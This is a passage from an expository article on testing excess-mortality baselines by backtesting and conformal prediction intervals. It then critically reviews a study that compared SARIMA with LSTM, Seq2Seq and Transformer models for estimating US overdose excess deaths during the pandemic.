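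## Can a projection be tested when its target never happened?

In *Optimal Ensemble Construction for Multi-Study Prediction*, Loewinger, Acosta Nunez and colleagues (2021) call a baseline model's performance "unverifiable" because nobody can observe expected deaths. They test their models on earlier years without a pandemic, and expect a model that predicts those years well to predict the counterfactual well too.

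In a backtest, the analyst fits the model to, say, 2010 to 2014, projects deaths for 2015 and compares the projection with the registered deaths. She then moves both periods forward a year and repeats the process. The model must use its own projections as inputs for the whole test year, as it would after a real shock.

Each test gives a percentage error, (projected − registered) / registered. The average of these errors is the model's bias, and the average of their absolute values is the mean absolute percentage error. A model that is 3% too high in one year and 3% too low in the next has no bias but a mean absolute percentage error of 3%. Bias does more harm in an excess-mortality study because it adds up over the years of a pandemic, while errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

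### Nine models in 20 countries

Schöley (2021) used weekly deaths from 20 European countries to give nine models the task that analysts faced in early 2020. Each of his five test series covered seven full years, summer to summer, and ended in late February (week 8). The models then had to predict the next 45 weeks. The test years were 2015 to 2019.

| Model | Error in ordinary years | Effect on estimated excess |
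|---|---|---|
| Five-year average of death rates | Predicted too many deaths, more than any other model | Too low |
| Five-year average of death counts | Predicted too few deaths | Too high |
| Serfling regression fitted only to spring and autumn weeks | Predicted too few deaths | Too high |
| Serfling regression fitted to all weeks, with population | Almost no bias | Small |
| The same without population | More bias than with population | Less reliable |
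| Smooth seasonal curve with a linear trend (with or without temperature) | Almost no bias without temperature, and no improvement with it | Small |
| Autoregressive trend (with or without temperature) | Tended to predict too many deaths | Somewhat too low |

Depending on the model, projections were off by an average of 1.9% to 3.4% for a whole year and 4.2% to 5.9% for a single week. Dividing the annual error by the P-score shows that it amounts to 19% to 34% of the excess when the P-score is 10%, and 38% to 68% when it is 5%. New Zealand's revised excess of 2.0% is about as large as the smallest average annual error.

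As in the earlier comparisons, the averages are biased because they ignore trends. The average of death counts was the less biased of the two because the effects of ageing and falling death rates partly cancel in it. Adjusting for population but not for falling death rates therefore made the baseline worse than adjusting for neither. The regression fitted to spring and autumn weeks is designed to detect influenza, so it projects an exceptionally mild winter instead of an ordinary one.

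The autoregressive models combined a first-order autoregressive trend with a straight line and a seasonal pattern that could change over time. They tended to predict too many deaths, which would make the excess look too small, though this bias was weaker than that of the average death rate. The backtest doesn't show whether the autoregressive term caused the bias, because the flexible seasonal pattern could have contributed.

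An analyst who looked only at absolute errors could have picked a biased model. The average of death counts and the spring-and-autumn regression both had low absolute errors for national yearly totals, but comparatively high errors when Schöley split the deaths by age and sex. Errors in different groups had probably cancelled in the total.

### Sixteen autoregressive models in 40 countries

Kontis, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *Lessons learned and lessons missed*, modelled weekly deaths in 40 industrialised countries with 16 autoregressive models. Every model has a linear trend, a seasonal pattern and an autoregressive term that reaches back one, two, four or eight weeks. Half of the models also link each month to the same month of the previous year, and half include temperature, so the 16 models cover every combination. Kontis and colleagues drew 2,000 simulated projections from each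 model and pooled them, so the interval includes the disagreement between models. They estimated 1,410,300 excess deaths from mid-February 2020 to mid-February 2021, or 15% more deaths than the baseline.

The backtest withheld the 52 weeks from mid-February in 2017, 2018 and 2019 and projected each period from the data before it. The average error was 1.8%, 0.5% and 2.2%, and the absolute error was between 8.0% and 8.7%. Coverage, the share of withheld data inside the 95% intervals, was 97%, 94% and 98%, and should be close to 95%.

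Kontis and colleagues describe the projections as unbiased, although the average error had the same sign in all three years. The overall average error of 1.5% is small compared with a total excess of 15%, but it is nearly as large as the entire increase of less than 2% that they estimated for a country such as Norway. Giving more weight to those of the 16 models with smaller backtest errors changed the excess by only 0.1% on average.

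The backtest left out seven countries whose records were too short, including the United States and Germany. These seven account for about 751,000 of the 1.41 million excess deaths in the published estimates, so more than half of the total depends on baselines that nobody had tested in those countries.

Loewinger and colleagues developed their method for such short records. They took each country in turn, pretended it had only one year of its own data, and predicted the next year's deaths with a weighted combination of models fitted to other countries. Each model's weight depended on how well it matched the country's own data. Borrowing from other countries substantially improved the predictions over test years from 2003 to 2019.

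### A plausibility check for the United States

Ruhm (2021), in *Excess Deaths in the United States During the First Year of COVID-19*, proposes the simpler check of comparing a baseline with the deaths registered a year earlier. From 2009 to 2019, counting years from March to February, US deaths rose by an average of 1.65% a year. The yearly change ranged from −1.21% to 3.51%, and deaths rose in eight of the ten years.

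Ruhm applied the check to four earlier studies of the pandemic. In three of them, the baseline was lower than the previous year's deaths, and in one of those the implied fall was far larger than any in the preceding decade. He concludes that such studies often overestimated the excess. About 2.87 million people died in the year before the pandemic, so a baseline that stays flat instead of rising by 1.65% overstates the excess by about 47,000 deaths.

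Ruhm estimated 646,514 excess deaths from March 2020 to February 2021. Kontis and colleagues, whose US baseline was not backtested, estimated 623,100 for a year that began two weeks earlier. The agreement is reassuring, but both methods assume the pre-pandemic trend would have continued, so they would share the error if it had been about to change anyway.

The check can expose an implausible baseline, but it cannot show that a plausible one is correct. Even a small fall is possible, since deaths fell in two of the ten years. The check is weakest when deaths vary widely from year to year. Yearly changes in US overdose deaths ranged from −3.0% to 23.3%, so almost any baseline for them would pass.

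Ruhm also distrusts narrow intervals, noting that the two ends of the 95% interval in one earlier study were less than 0.4% apart. His own interval extends about 49,000 deaths, or 1.7% of the baseline, on either side of the estimate. That is only about one standard deviation of past yearly changes, so it may also be too narrow.

### A good fit does not make a good forecast

Leger, Rizzi and Basellini (2025), in *Modelling and short-term forecasting of seasonal mortality*, tested three versions of Serfling's regression on monthly death rates from 25 European countries. The simplest has a straight trend and a fixed seasonal wave. The second lets the trend curve, and the most flexible also lets the size of the wave change over time.

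With five years of data, the most flexible version fitted best in 20 of the 25 countries, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. But it had the lowest absolute percentage error in predicting the following year in only one country, while the simplest version had the lowest in 18. With ten years of data, the version with a bending trend and a fixed wave did best most often, in 13 countries. The margins were small, though. For Germany, the three versions' errors ranged from 3.84% to 4.06% with five years of data and from 3.62% to 3.91% with ten, so counting the countries where each version did best exaggerates the differences.

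A close fit to the past is therefore poor evidence for a baseline. *A factorial comparison of excess mortality models for Germany* (2026) fitted 764 workable models to deaths from 2000 to 2019, judged them by their fit and by the excess they gave for 2020 to 2024, and recommended 208. It rejected constant and quadratic trends because their projections diverge, and models that ignore age because they give an implausibly high excess. It has an independent reason to reject models that ignore age, since a trend in the total can differ from the trend within every age group. Without such a reason, rejecting a baseline because its excess looks wrong requires already knowing roughly what the excess was, which is what the baseline was supposed to estimate.

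### Why one test year is not enough

*Statistical vs. Deep Learning Models for Estimating Substance Overdose Excess Mortality* selected its models by their errors in 2019 alone. With only one year of errors, an analyst cannot separate a model's bias from chance.

Suppose one model is unbiased and another always projects 2% too many deaths. Registered deaths in ordinary years scatter around the expected number with a standard deviation of 2%. The biased model has the smaller error whenever deaths are more than 1% above the expected number, which happens in 31% of years. If we add a third model that always projects 2% too few deaths, one of the biased models has a smaller error than the unbiased one in 62% of years. With five independent test years, that figure falls to 26%.

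The twelve months of 2019 count as fewer than twelve independent tests because they share a winter and a trend. Schöley's results give a rough sense of how correlated errors within a year are. The average weekly error was 4.2% to 5.9%. If weekly errors were independent, the average error over 45 weeks would be 0.6% to 0.9%, but the actual yearly errors were three to four times as large.

Repeating the test over more years helps. *Real-time monitoring of excess mortality under a new endemic regime* used the preceding ten years to project each year from 2010 to 2018, giving nine test years per European country. Adding countries helps less than it seems to, because a severe influenza season or heat wave often hits neighbouring countries in the same year.

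### The horizon and the process

A backtest estimates how large a model's errors are in ordinary years at the horizon tested. For a short shock, that is close to what an analyst needs to know. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* compared three models on daily deaths in early 2025, leaving out the week of the blackout, and used the best one to project deaths for that week. The blackout week was surrounded by ordinary ones, much like the weeks used to test the model.

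A pandemic baseline for 2023 projects four years past the last pre-pandemic data, but most backtests project only one year ahead. Leger and colleagues advise using their models for one to three years, although they compared them one year ahead. Testing longer horizons requires much longer records. With data from 2010 to 2019 and a five-year reference period, an analyst can run five one-year tests but only two four-year tests, for 2015 to 2018 and 2016 to 2019, which have three years in common.

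A backtest also cannot measure the error from a regime shift after 2019, such as the arrival of a new drug. Changes within the test years increase the measured error, so the backtest makes some allowance for similar changes but none for larger ones.

### Why closeness to pandemic deaths is not accuracy

It is tempting to score a model on the pandemic years themselves, because the registered deaths are available. But the difference between registered deaths and the baseline is the estimated excess:

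average error = average of |O − E|

If registered deaths exceed the baseline in every month, this average error equals the average monthly excess. Ranking models by it puts the model that estimates the smallest excess first.

Suppose that 6,000 people a month would have died without the pandemic and that 6,600 die with it. A perfect baseline of 6,000 differs from the registered deaths by 600, an error of 9.1%. A baseline of 6,300 has an error of only 4.5%, but it halves the estimated excess. A baseline of 6,600 has no error and gives an excess of zero. The model with the lowest error would probably be one caught in the feedback trap, since its inputs include the pandemic deaths.

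The overdose comparison states that accuracy is undefined for counterfactual scenarios, yet it ranks its models by how close their projections are to the deaths registered from 2020 to 2023. Coverage has the same problem in those years. If a baseline's 95% interval contains most of the death counts registered during a shock, the model implies little excess mortality, but this doesn't show whether the interval is well calibrated. Closeness to the registered deaths would indicate a good projection only if the analyst already knew that the shock had hardly changed the number of deaths.

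### Prediction intervals from past errors

An analyst can also use backtest errors to set the width of the prediction interval. *Empirical prediction intervals applied to short term mortality forecasts and excess deaths* (Duerst and Schöley, 2024) does this for weekly deaths in 23 countries with records going back to at least 2000. Duerst and Schöley cut each record into eight overlapping series, each with five years for fitting and two for prediction. They used errors from the five earliest series to set the intervals and the next two series to test them. The last series covered the pandemic.

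Standard intervals, whose relative width stays the same all year, contained 93% of deaths in the test series, close to the intended 95%, but coverage was 85% in winter and 99% in autumn. The intervals built from past errors contained 91% overall, 89% in winter and 94% in autumn. They are wider in winter because influenza is hard to predict. In France, deaths in an ordinary winter week have up to a 20% chance of being at least 10% above the baseline, compared with almost no chance in spring, so a 10% excess in a single winter week is weak evidence that anything unusual has happened.

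Machine-learning researchers use a similar idea under the name conformal prediction. Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*, describe its most common form, split conformal prediction. The analyst fits the model to one part of the data, predicts the other part, and records the size of each error. Let n be the number of errors and α the share of misses she accepts, 0.05 for a 95% interval. She sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at rank

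(1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

This error is the margin on either side of every new projection. With 99 errors and α = 0.05, it is the 95th smallest.

The method makes no assumption about the model or the shape of the error distribution, but it requires the 99 old errors and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. The new error is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it falls within the margin at least 95% of the time.

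The rank cannot be larger than n, as *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) states. A 95% interval therefore needs at least 19 errors. The overdose comparison has only twelve monthly errors from one test year, and an interval based on the largest of them guarantees only 12/13 coverage, or about 92%.

Monthly deaths are not exchangeable, because they depend on earlier months and follow seasons and trends. Stocker and colleagues show that the dependence alone does little harm if the series is stationary and its memory fades quickly, and *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) also derives limits on the coverage lost to dependence. A change in the distribution is the serious problem. Stocker and colleagues give the example of a website whose traffic triples after a viral video, which makes intervals based on errors from earlier months useless.

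*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) can guarantee nearly the intended coverage after a sudden change in the data only when plenty of data have arrived since the change. Analysts of excess mortality never get such data on deaths without the shock, because every death count after the shock begins includes its effects.

Some conformal methods adjust the interval as new observations arrive, widening it after each miss. In *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting*, Sabashvili (2026) finds that one such method, adaptive conformal inference, reached its intended coverage on ordinary sales data. Applied to a mortality baseline, it would recreate the feedback trap, because each pandemic month outside the interval would count as a miss and the interval would widen until it contained the pandemic deaths.

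### From one-year errors to a four-year interval

Errors at different horizons are not exchangeable either, because a projection 48 months ahead is usually less accurate than one a month ahead. Sabashvili therefore recommends a separate margin for each horizon. In his benchmark of 12-month ARIMA forecasts for more than 3,000 monthly sales series, this method reached the intended 90% coverage and gave the best balance between coverage and interval width. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) instead rescales the errors so that the larger ones at later horizons do not dominate. Both approaches need past errors at every horizon, and a one-year backtest contains none for month 48.

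The usual substitute is to apply the one-year margin to all four years. With the standard errors given earlier for the three example models, a margin that contains the death count 95% of the time in month 12 does so in month 48 95% of the time for the AR(1) model with φ = 0.8, about 90% when φ = 0.95, and 67% for a random walk. *Constructing prediction intervals for the age distribution of deaths* (2025) also warns that the coverage of split conformal intervals deteriorates in time series as the horizon lengthens.

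Duerst and Schöley found that the weekly error in their data hardly grew over 100 weeks, so they left the forecast horizon out of their intervals. But influenza and heat waves cause much of the error in a single week and can hide a small error in the trend. A baseline that is 1% too low is hard to notice when weekly errors are around 5%, yet with a four-year baseline of 288,000 deaths it produces 2,880 false excess deaths. Duerst and Schöley leave open how large an excess must be for such intervals to detect it over periods longer than a week.

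## Did neural networks project overdose deaths better than SARIMA?

US overdose deaths are much harder to project than deaths from all causes because they vary far more from year to year and rose steeply over the long run. The age-adjusted rate went from 8.9 deaths per 100,000 people in 2003 to 32.6 in 2022 (Garnett and Miniño, 2024, *Drug Overdose Deaths in the United States, 2003–2023*). The rise came in waves as the drugs changed: the first from prescription opioids in the 1990s, the second from heroin around 2010, and the third from 2013, mainly from fentanyl, a cheap and very potent synthetic opioid (Moghtaderi, Zocchi and colleagues, 2023, *Estimating the uncertain effect of the COVID pandemic on drug overdoses*). To estimate the pandemic's effect on overdoses, an analyst has to judge where the third wave was heading at the end of 2019.

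Sukanya Krishna, Marie-Laure Charpignon and Maimuna Majumder compared SARIMA with several neural networks on this task in *Statistical vs. Deep Learning Models for Estimating Substance Overdose Excess Mortality*. They conclude that an LSTM network gives a more reliable baseline than SARIMA, but their tables give little support for this. They are deploying their software with 15 state health departments, which could use the estimates to apply for federal money or to decide where to send naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses.

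### The design of the comparison

Krishna and colleagues used monthly national death counts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for January 2015 to December 2023. They counted a death if its underlying cause was poisoning and the death certificate also listed an opioid, cocaine, another stimulant, a benzodiazepine or alcohol.

Krishna and colleagues first fitted many versions of each model to monthly data from 2015 to 2018 and tested them on 2019. The versions of each network differed in settings such as how many past months it received as input (3 to 12). Training starts from random weights, so the same network trained twice gives two different projections. They therefore trained each version of a network 30 times and averaged the results. For each type of model, they kept the version with the smallest root-mean-square error in 2019, a measure that squares the errors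 before averaging them and so gives large misses extra weight.

They then refitted the chosen versions to 2015–2019 and projected January 2020 to December 2023.

### How the models turn past deaths into a projection

The SARIMA search resulted in SARIMA(1,0,0)(1,1,1)12, the model of year-on-year changes described earlier. It has only three coefficients, not counting the error variance and any constant.

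An LSTM reads its window of past months one at a time and keeps a set of numbers as its memory. At each month t, it computes three gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1, from that month's deaths and its own previous output h(t−1). The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory to keep, the input gate i how much new information g to add, and the output gate o how much of the result to pass on:

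c(t) = f(t) × c(t−1) + i(t) × g(t)

h(t) = o(t) × tanh(c(t))

Here c is the memory, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The memory changes slowly, like a long average, when f = 0.9 and i = 0.1, and follows the latest month when f = 0.1 and i = 0.9. The network learns from the data when to do each. After the last month in the window, a final layer turns the output into a predicted number of deaths.

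The chosen LSTM had two layers and a five-month window. At the smaller of the two layer widths that Krishna and colleagues tried, it would have about 50,000 adjustable weights. With that window, 48 months of data yield only 43 training examples.

Seq2Seq uses two recurrent networks. An encoder compresses seven months of data into a list of 64 numbers, and a decoder forecasts future months from that list. Both use gated recurrent units, which are simpler than LSTM units and have no separate memory cell. A second version adds attention, which lets the decoder also use the encoder's output for each of the seven months.

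A Transformer has no memory that passes from month to month. It converts each of the seven months in its window into 64 numbers and adds a code for the month's position. It then scores how relevant each month is to each of the others, and turns the scores s into weights:

weight of month j = exp(s(j)) / (sum of exp(s) over all months in the window)

The weights are positive and add up to one, so each result is a weighted average. Later layers use these averages to project the next month's deaths.

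Two features of these designs affect a four-year baseline. None of the chosen networks had a 12-month window, so none could compare a month with the same month a year earlier, as SARIMA does. There is also a highest number of deaths an LSTM can predict, because its outputs h always lie between −1 and 1, and the final layer multiplies them by fixed weights and adds them up. The weights it learned from 2015 to 2019 determine where a rising projection levels off, and those years contain no information about where the fentanyl wave would have ended.

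### The scores

| Model | Root-mean-square error in 2019, deaths a month | Coverage in 2019 | Average deviation from registered deaths, 2020–2023 | Coverage, 2020–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARIMA | 402 | 53.7% | 23.9% | 47.9% |
| LSTM | 293 | 96.7% | 17.1% | 68.8% |
| Seq2Seq | 217 | 76.6% | 27.9% | 45.8% |
| Seq2Seq with attention | 234 | 89.1% | 26.8% | 47.9% |
| Transformer | 334 | 90.2% | 32.0% | 43.8% |

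Krishna and colleagues estimate the total excess at about 74,000 deaths with the LSTM, 103,000 with SARIMA and up to 143,000 with the Transformer.

The published totals confirm that deviations from deaths registered during the shock measure the estimated excess, not the baseline's accuracy. The LSTM's projections differed from registered deaths by an average of 1,540 a month, or about 74,000 over 48 months. SARIMA's differed by 2,150 a month, or about 103,000 over the same period. The LSTM ranks first because it gives the smallest excess.

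The Transformer's published total of 143,000 deaths is too high. It equals 48 times the root-mean-square deviation of 2,980 deaths a month, which is larger than the average deviation unless every month deviates by the same amount. Multiplying the average deviation of 2,860 by 48 months gives about 137,000. The same calculation gives about 120,000 for Seq2Seq and 116,000 for Seq2Seq with attention.

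The deviations are percentages of registered deaths, so they can be converted into P-scores. If the excess is a share m of registered deaths, the P-score is m / (1 − m), which gives about 21% for the LSTM, about 31% for SARIMA and about 47% for the Transformer.

### Did the LSTM win in 2019?

The errors in 2019 are a fair test because the pandemic had not yet changed the number of deaths. Krishna and colleagues write that the LSTM had the lowest error that year, but in their table both versions of Seq2Seq had smaller errors by every measure. Seq2Seq was off by an average of 3.0% and the LSTM by 4.0%. To choose among versions of the same model, they took the one with the smallest root-mean-square error in 2019. If they had chosen among different models the same way, they would have picked Seq2Seq, and their preferred estimate would have been about 120,000 excess deaths instead of 74,000.

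That would not have made 120,000 the right answer. The gap between Seq2Seq and the LSTM in 2019 is about 76 deaths a month, little more than 1% of monthly deaths, and could easily arise by chance in a single test year. SARIMA had the largest error of the five models in 2019, so the networks may well be better at projecting one ordinary year. But the two networks with the smallest errors that year gave larger excess estimates than SARIMA, while the LSTM gave a smaller one, so the networks as a group don't show how to correct SARIMA's estimate.

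Krishna and colleagues also defend their choice of the LSTM by citing its coverage in 2019, which was the closest to 95%. They note that its projection followed the rise in deaths visible in late 2019, while the other networks projected flat or gently declining deaths. They accept that nobody can establish the true number and recommend comparing several models and reporting a range.

### What the coverage figures can show

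The argument from coverage depends on how the intervals were made. Krishna and colleagues describe taking each network's errors in the twelve months of 2019 and using their 95th percentile as a fixed margin on either side of every projected month. An interval made this way covers at least eleven of those twelve months, or 92%, however inaccurate the network is. But the published coverage for 2019 ranges from 76.6% to 96.7%, so at least some of these figures must come from a different procedure. The SARIMA figure of 53.65% is also odd, because it is not a possible share of twelve months and SARIMA gives the same projection on every run, so averaging over runs can't explain it.

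The coverage for 2020 to 2023 does not fit the description either. The Transformer's deviations averaged 2,860 deaths a month, with a root-mean-square of 2,980, so they were fairly similar in size. For 21 of the 48 months (43.8%) to fall inside the interval, the margin would have to be at least about 1,900 deaths. But the Transformer's root-mean-square error in 2019 was 334, so no month's error that year could have exceeded 334 × √12, or about 1,160. A fixed margin is also inconsistent with a figure caption in the paper, which describes the LSTM's bounds as widening with the horizon.

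SARIMA's intervals were probably too narrow, since they missed about half of the 2019 observations. But the published numbers are too inconsistent to show that the LSTM's uncertainty estimates are well calibrated.

### Retraining, refitting and the horizon

The LSTM's estimate also depends on the random weights that training starts from. Over 100 training runs of the same network on the same data, the average monthly deviation had a standard deviation of 353 deaths, or about 17,000 over 48 months. One run in three would therefore give a total below about 58,000 or above about 91,000. SARIMA gives the same estimate every time. The published 74,000 averages many runs, which removes most of this variation, but a health department that trained the network once could not tell how far its total was from that average.

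The choice of reference period matters even more. In an appendix, Krishna and colleagues fit the models to 2010–2017 and choose among versions by their errors in 2018. SARIMA's average deviation during the pandemic years drops to 16.8%, slightly less than the LSTM's 17.1%. SARIMA now estimates an average of 1,519 excess deaths a month, or about 73,000 over 48 months, some 30,000 fewer than with the later reference period. Changing the reference period therefore moved the SARIMA estimate as much as switching from SARIMA to the LSTM did. Krishna and colleagues treat the appendix as confirming their ranking because the LSTM still had higher coverage (52% against 27%).

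The drop probably occurred because overdose deaths climbed steeply until 2017 and then levelled off. Moghtaderi and colleagues give the rate per 100,000 as 15.8 in 2015, 21.5 in 2017 and 21.2 in 2019. A model fitted to data up to 2017 continues the climb, whereas one fitted up to 2019 has two flat years at the end of its data.

Another appendix gives the projections' average monthly deviation from registered deaths over one, two, three and four years. Multiplying each average by the number of months it covers, then subtracting the total for the preceding period, gives an approximate excess for each year, provided that registered deaths exceeded the projection in nearly every month.

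| Model | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 15,100 | 24,800 | 20,500 | 14,100 |
| SARIMA | 16,600 | 29,700 | 30,100 | 26,600 |
| Seq2Seq | 18,700 | 34,200 | 35,500 | 32,400 |
| Transformer | 22,500 | 38,300 | 39,400 | 36,300 |

The LSTM's and SARIMA's estimates of excess deaths differ by only 1,500 in 2020. By 2023 SARIMA's estimate is nearly twice the LSTM's, entirely because the two baselines have different shapes. Based on the deviations and percentages in the paper, registered deaths averaged about 9,000 a month from 2020 to 2023, compared with about 6,100 in 2019. The LSTM's baseline averaged about 7,500 a month, a fifth above the 2019 level. SARIMA's averaged about 6,900, and the Transformer's about 6,100, the same as in 2019.

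Krishna and colleagues suggest that attention made the other networks' projections flat, because it averages over past months. This is plausible for the Transformer, since an average of past months can't exceed the highest of them, although the later layers could in principle add a trend. But attention can't be the whole explanation, because the plain Seq2Seq network doesn't use it and its projections were just as flat. With so few training examples, any of these networks may have learned only that next month usually resembles the recent past. The LSTM's rising projection is no easier to justify than the flat ones. For much of the four years, its baseline was probably above every month in its training data, so the network was taking its own projections as inputs outside the range it was trained on.

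### Were deaths going to rise anyway?

The best argument for the LSTM is that it followed the late-2019 rise, because this concerns the counterfactual and not the pandemic years. The rise was real. The total hardly changed between 2017 and 2019 because two trends offset each other. The rate of deaths involving synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, rose from 7.9 to 10.3 per 100,000, while the rate for all other drugs fell from 13.6 to 10.8. In mid-2019 the rate for other drugs stopped falling and the synthetic-opioid rate began to rise faster. A model of total deaths, whether SARIMA or a neural network, is fitted only to the flat total and the upturn at its end.

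Fentanyl was also reaching new places. Deaths from synthetic opioids, which had been concentrated in states east of the Mississippi, began rising elsewhere in 2019. In San Francisco, total overdose deaths rose from 241 in 2018 to 436 in 2019, with most of the 2019 deaths in the second half of the year. In a preprint of their study, Moghtaderi and colleagues cite these figures to dispute an earlier paper that attributed the city's later increase to the pandemic.

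Moghtaderi and colleagues tested how much of the national rise in overdose deaths the earlier trend could explain. They fitted a fourth-order polynomial, a curve that can bend up to three times, to rolling twelve-month death rates up to February 2020, and extended it to March 2021. The curve fitted to data from 2017 onwards predicted 97% of the 2020 rate. They also tried earlier and later start dates for the pandemic, and found no sign that the trend changed around March 2020. Emergency department visits for overdoses rose at about the same rate before and during the pandemic. They conclude that the earlier trend can explain most of the rise, but acknowledge that they can't establish the cause without an unaffected control group.

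The polynomial is the weak point because, like the German spline, it is a flexible curve that continues in its latest direction, which here was steeply up. The curve fitted to data from 2015 agreed with the 2017 curve early on, but by early 2021 it predicted 35.7 deaths per 100,000, while the 2017 curve predicted 29.8 and the registered rate was 29.4. The gap between the two curves amounts to nearly 20,000 deaths a year.

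The 2019 trend accounts for only part of the rise in synthetic-opioid deaths in 2020. The twelve-month death rate rose by about 1.6 during 2019 and by about 6.2 during 2020. If it had risen by 1.6 again, it would have ended 2020 about 4.6 lower, a difference of some 15,000 deaths. That happens to match the LSTM's excess for 2020, but both numbers depend on the assumption that the acceleration would not have continued.

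### The spike of spring 2020

Monthly data point more clearly to a pandemic effect than rolling totals do, because a twelve-month total spreads a sudden jump over a year. *Forecasted and Observed Drug Overdose Deaths in the US* (Cartus, Li and colleagues, 2022) counted 5,592 overdose deaths in December 2019, 9,883 in May 2020 and 6,467 in September. *Evolution of an epidemic*, which compared opioid deaths in four US regions with a projected trend, also found that the excess peaked in May 2020 in three regions, but in August 2021 in the West. *Trends in Drug Overdose Mortality in Ohio* (Currie, Schnell and colleagues, 2021), which covered the first seven months of the pandemic, found that fentanyl deaths jumped in April and May and were back near their earlier level by August.

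The timing suggests that the supply of fentanyl was not the only thing that changed. In *Excess Fatal Overdoses in the United States During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Chandra, Charpignon and colleagues (2024) found that deaths involving every substance they studied, including alcohol and benzodiazepines, were significantly above projection in March to May 2020. Deaths involving benzodiazepines, cocaine and prescription-type opioids later returned nearly to the projected level, and heroin deaths fell below it. Deaths involving synthetic opioids, stimulants such as methamphetamine, and alcohol stayed high. A single death can be counted under several substances, so fentanyl could have contributed to some of the other increases, but it is unlikely to explain deaths from alcohol poisoning.

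The pandemic may also have changed the drug supply. Chandra and colleagues suggest that border closures and disrupted trade made heroin scarcer and encouraged traffickers to replace it with fentanyl, which is far easier to smuggle because a dose is so small. If so, the pandemic caused some of the fentanyl deaths, even though fentanyl was already spreading. An analyst then could not separate fentanyl's contribution to the rise from the pandemic's without knowing how fast fentanyl would have spread with open borders.

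### Earlier estimates with the same kind of model

Chandra and colleagues fitted a SARIMA model to data from January 2015 to February 2020 and used it to project overdose deaths for the 18 months from March 2020 to August 2021. They projected 135,191 deaths, but 160,859 people died, an excess of 25,668 (95% interval 2,811 to 48,524). Charpignon is an author of both this study and the comparison with neural networks.

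Chandra and colleagues' study, which used SARIMA, found a P-score of 19%. For 2020 and 2021 together, a period with almost the same midpoint, the comparison's SARIMA gives about 28% and its LSTM about 23%. Relative to registered deaths, one SARIMA model therefore gave a higher baseline than the LSTM and the other gave a lower one. The two SARIMA studies selected different versions of the model and defined overdose deaths differently, and one included two extra months of data at the end of the reference period, when deaths were already rising. Together, these differences changed the estimate by more than switching from SARIMA to a neural network did.

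Krishna and colleagues consider Chandra and colleagues' interval too wide to be useful, and attribute its width to SARIMA's difficulty with nonlinear change. But the interval extends 17% of the baseline on either side, and overdose deaths had sometimes changed by more than that in a single year. Justifying a narrower interval would require some reason to think that these deaths had become more predictable.

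To check their method, Chandra and colleagues replaced SARIMA with a smoothing method that weights recent months more heavily and tends to project exponential growth. Of the states with significant excess, 76% were the same under both methods. They also found no significant excess in any state before the pandemic, but that check is easy to pass with intervals this wide.

Their results by state fit neither explanation neatly. Oregon had 50% more deaths than projected, as might be expected if fentanyl was arriving in the West, and Connecticut and New Jersey, where it had arrived earlier, had no excess. But Tennessee, Kentucky and West Virginia, all east of the Mississippi, were among the states with the highest excess.

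The autoregressive baselines in other studies were even lower. Cartus and colleagues used an ARIMA model with one difference. Its projection stayed flat from March 2020, which gave 7,601 excess deaths for the rest of the year. They warn that this count may be too high because a flat projection leaves out the rise that was already under way. The baseline in a study by Faust and colleagues even fell over the summer of 2020, which Moghtaderi and colleagues call unreasonable in the preprint.

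The estimates for 2020 alone show how much depends on what would have happened to the trend.

| Baseline for 2020 | Estimated excess overdose deaths |
|---|---|
| Transformer, about flat at the 2019 level | 22,500 |
| SARIMA (Krishna and colleagues) | 16,600 |
| LSTM | 15,100 |
| Flat ARIMA from 8 March (Cartus and colleagues) | 7,600 |
| Polynomial fitted from 2017 (Moghtaderi and colleagues) | about 1,100 |
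| Polynomial fitted from 2015 (Moghtaderi and colleagues) | about −12,600 |

The last two rows compare the highest twelve-month rate in 2020, 28.4 per 100,000, with the highest on each curve (28.1 and 32.2), for a population of 331 million. The studies also count overdoses slightly differently, and Cartus and colleagues left out Connecticut and North Carolina, but these differences are small compared with the range of the estimates. Registered overdose deaths rose by about 22,000 from 2019 to 2020, so using the Transformer's baseline in effect attributes the whole rise to the pandemic. *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026) cites an estimate that up to 49% of the rise, or about 11,000 deaths, was related to COVID-19 and the restrictions.

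### After the peak

Overdose deaths have since fallen faster than they rose. Dasgupta puts the peak at 112,418 in the year to August 2023 and the total for the year to April 2026 at 66,937, a fall of 40%. CDC's *Drug Overdose Deaths in the United States, 2023–2024* (2026) gives 79,384 deaths for 2024, when the death rate from synthetic opioids fell by 36%. Becker's Behavioral Health's *US drug overdose deaths drop for 3rd consecutive year* gives CDC's estimate for 2025 as 69,973, about the same as in 2019. Jennings's *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling* (2026) reports a 12% drop in the year to March 2026, although deaths rose in 430 counties. These CDC counts leave out poisoning by alcohol alone, so they are slightly lower than those the models used.

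Judged by closeness to registered deaths, the LSTM was the best network for 2020 to 2023, but the Transformer would probably be the best for 2025. After the fall, registered deaths in 2025 were back near the Transformer's flat projection and well below the LSTM's average baseline of about 90,000 a year.

The return of deaths to the 2019 level doesn't show what would have happened without the pandemic. If the pandemic caused most of the rise, deaths might have fallen because its effects wore off, and a flat baseline would be roughly right throughout. If fentanyl would have caused a similar wave anyway, that wave would presumably have receded too, and the true baseline would rise far above all five projections before falling again. Monthly deaths from 2015 to 2019 are equally consistent with both possibilities. Dasgupta finds that increases in overdose deaths closely followed the waves of coronavirus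 variants, most clearly in the South, but also that regional differences are evidence against any single cause for the turn in 2023.

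## Would forecasters pretrained on many time series do better?

The LSTM in the overdose comparison had to learn about 50,000 weights from 43 training examples. A pretrained forecaster avoids this problem because its developers have already trained it on a large collection of unrelated series, such as electricity use, road traffic, retail sales and weather. The analyst gives it the monthly deaths up to December 2019, and it returns a projection without any refitting. In symbols,

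ŷ(T+h) = f(y(1), …, y(T); θ)

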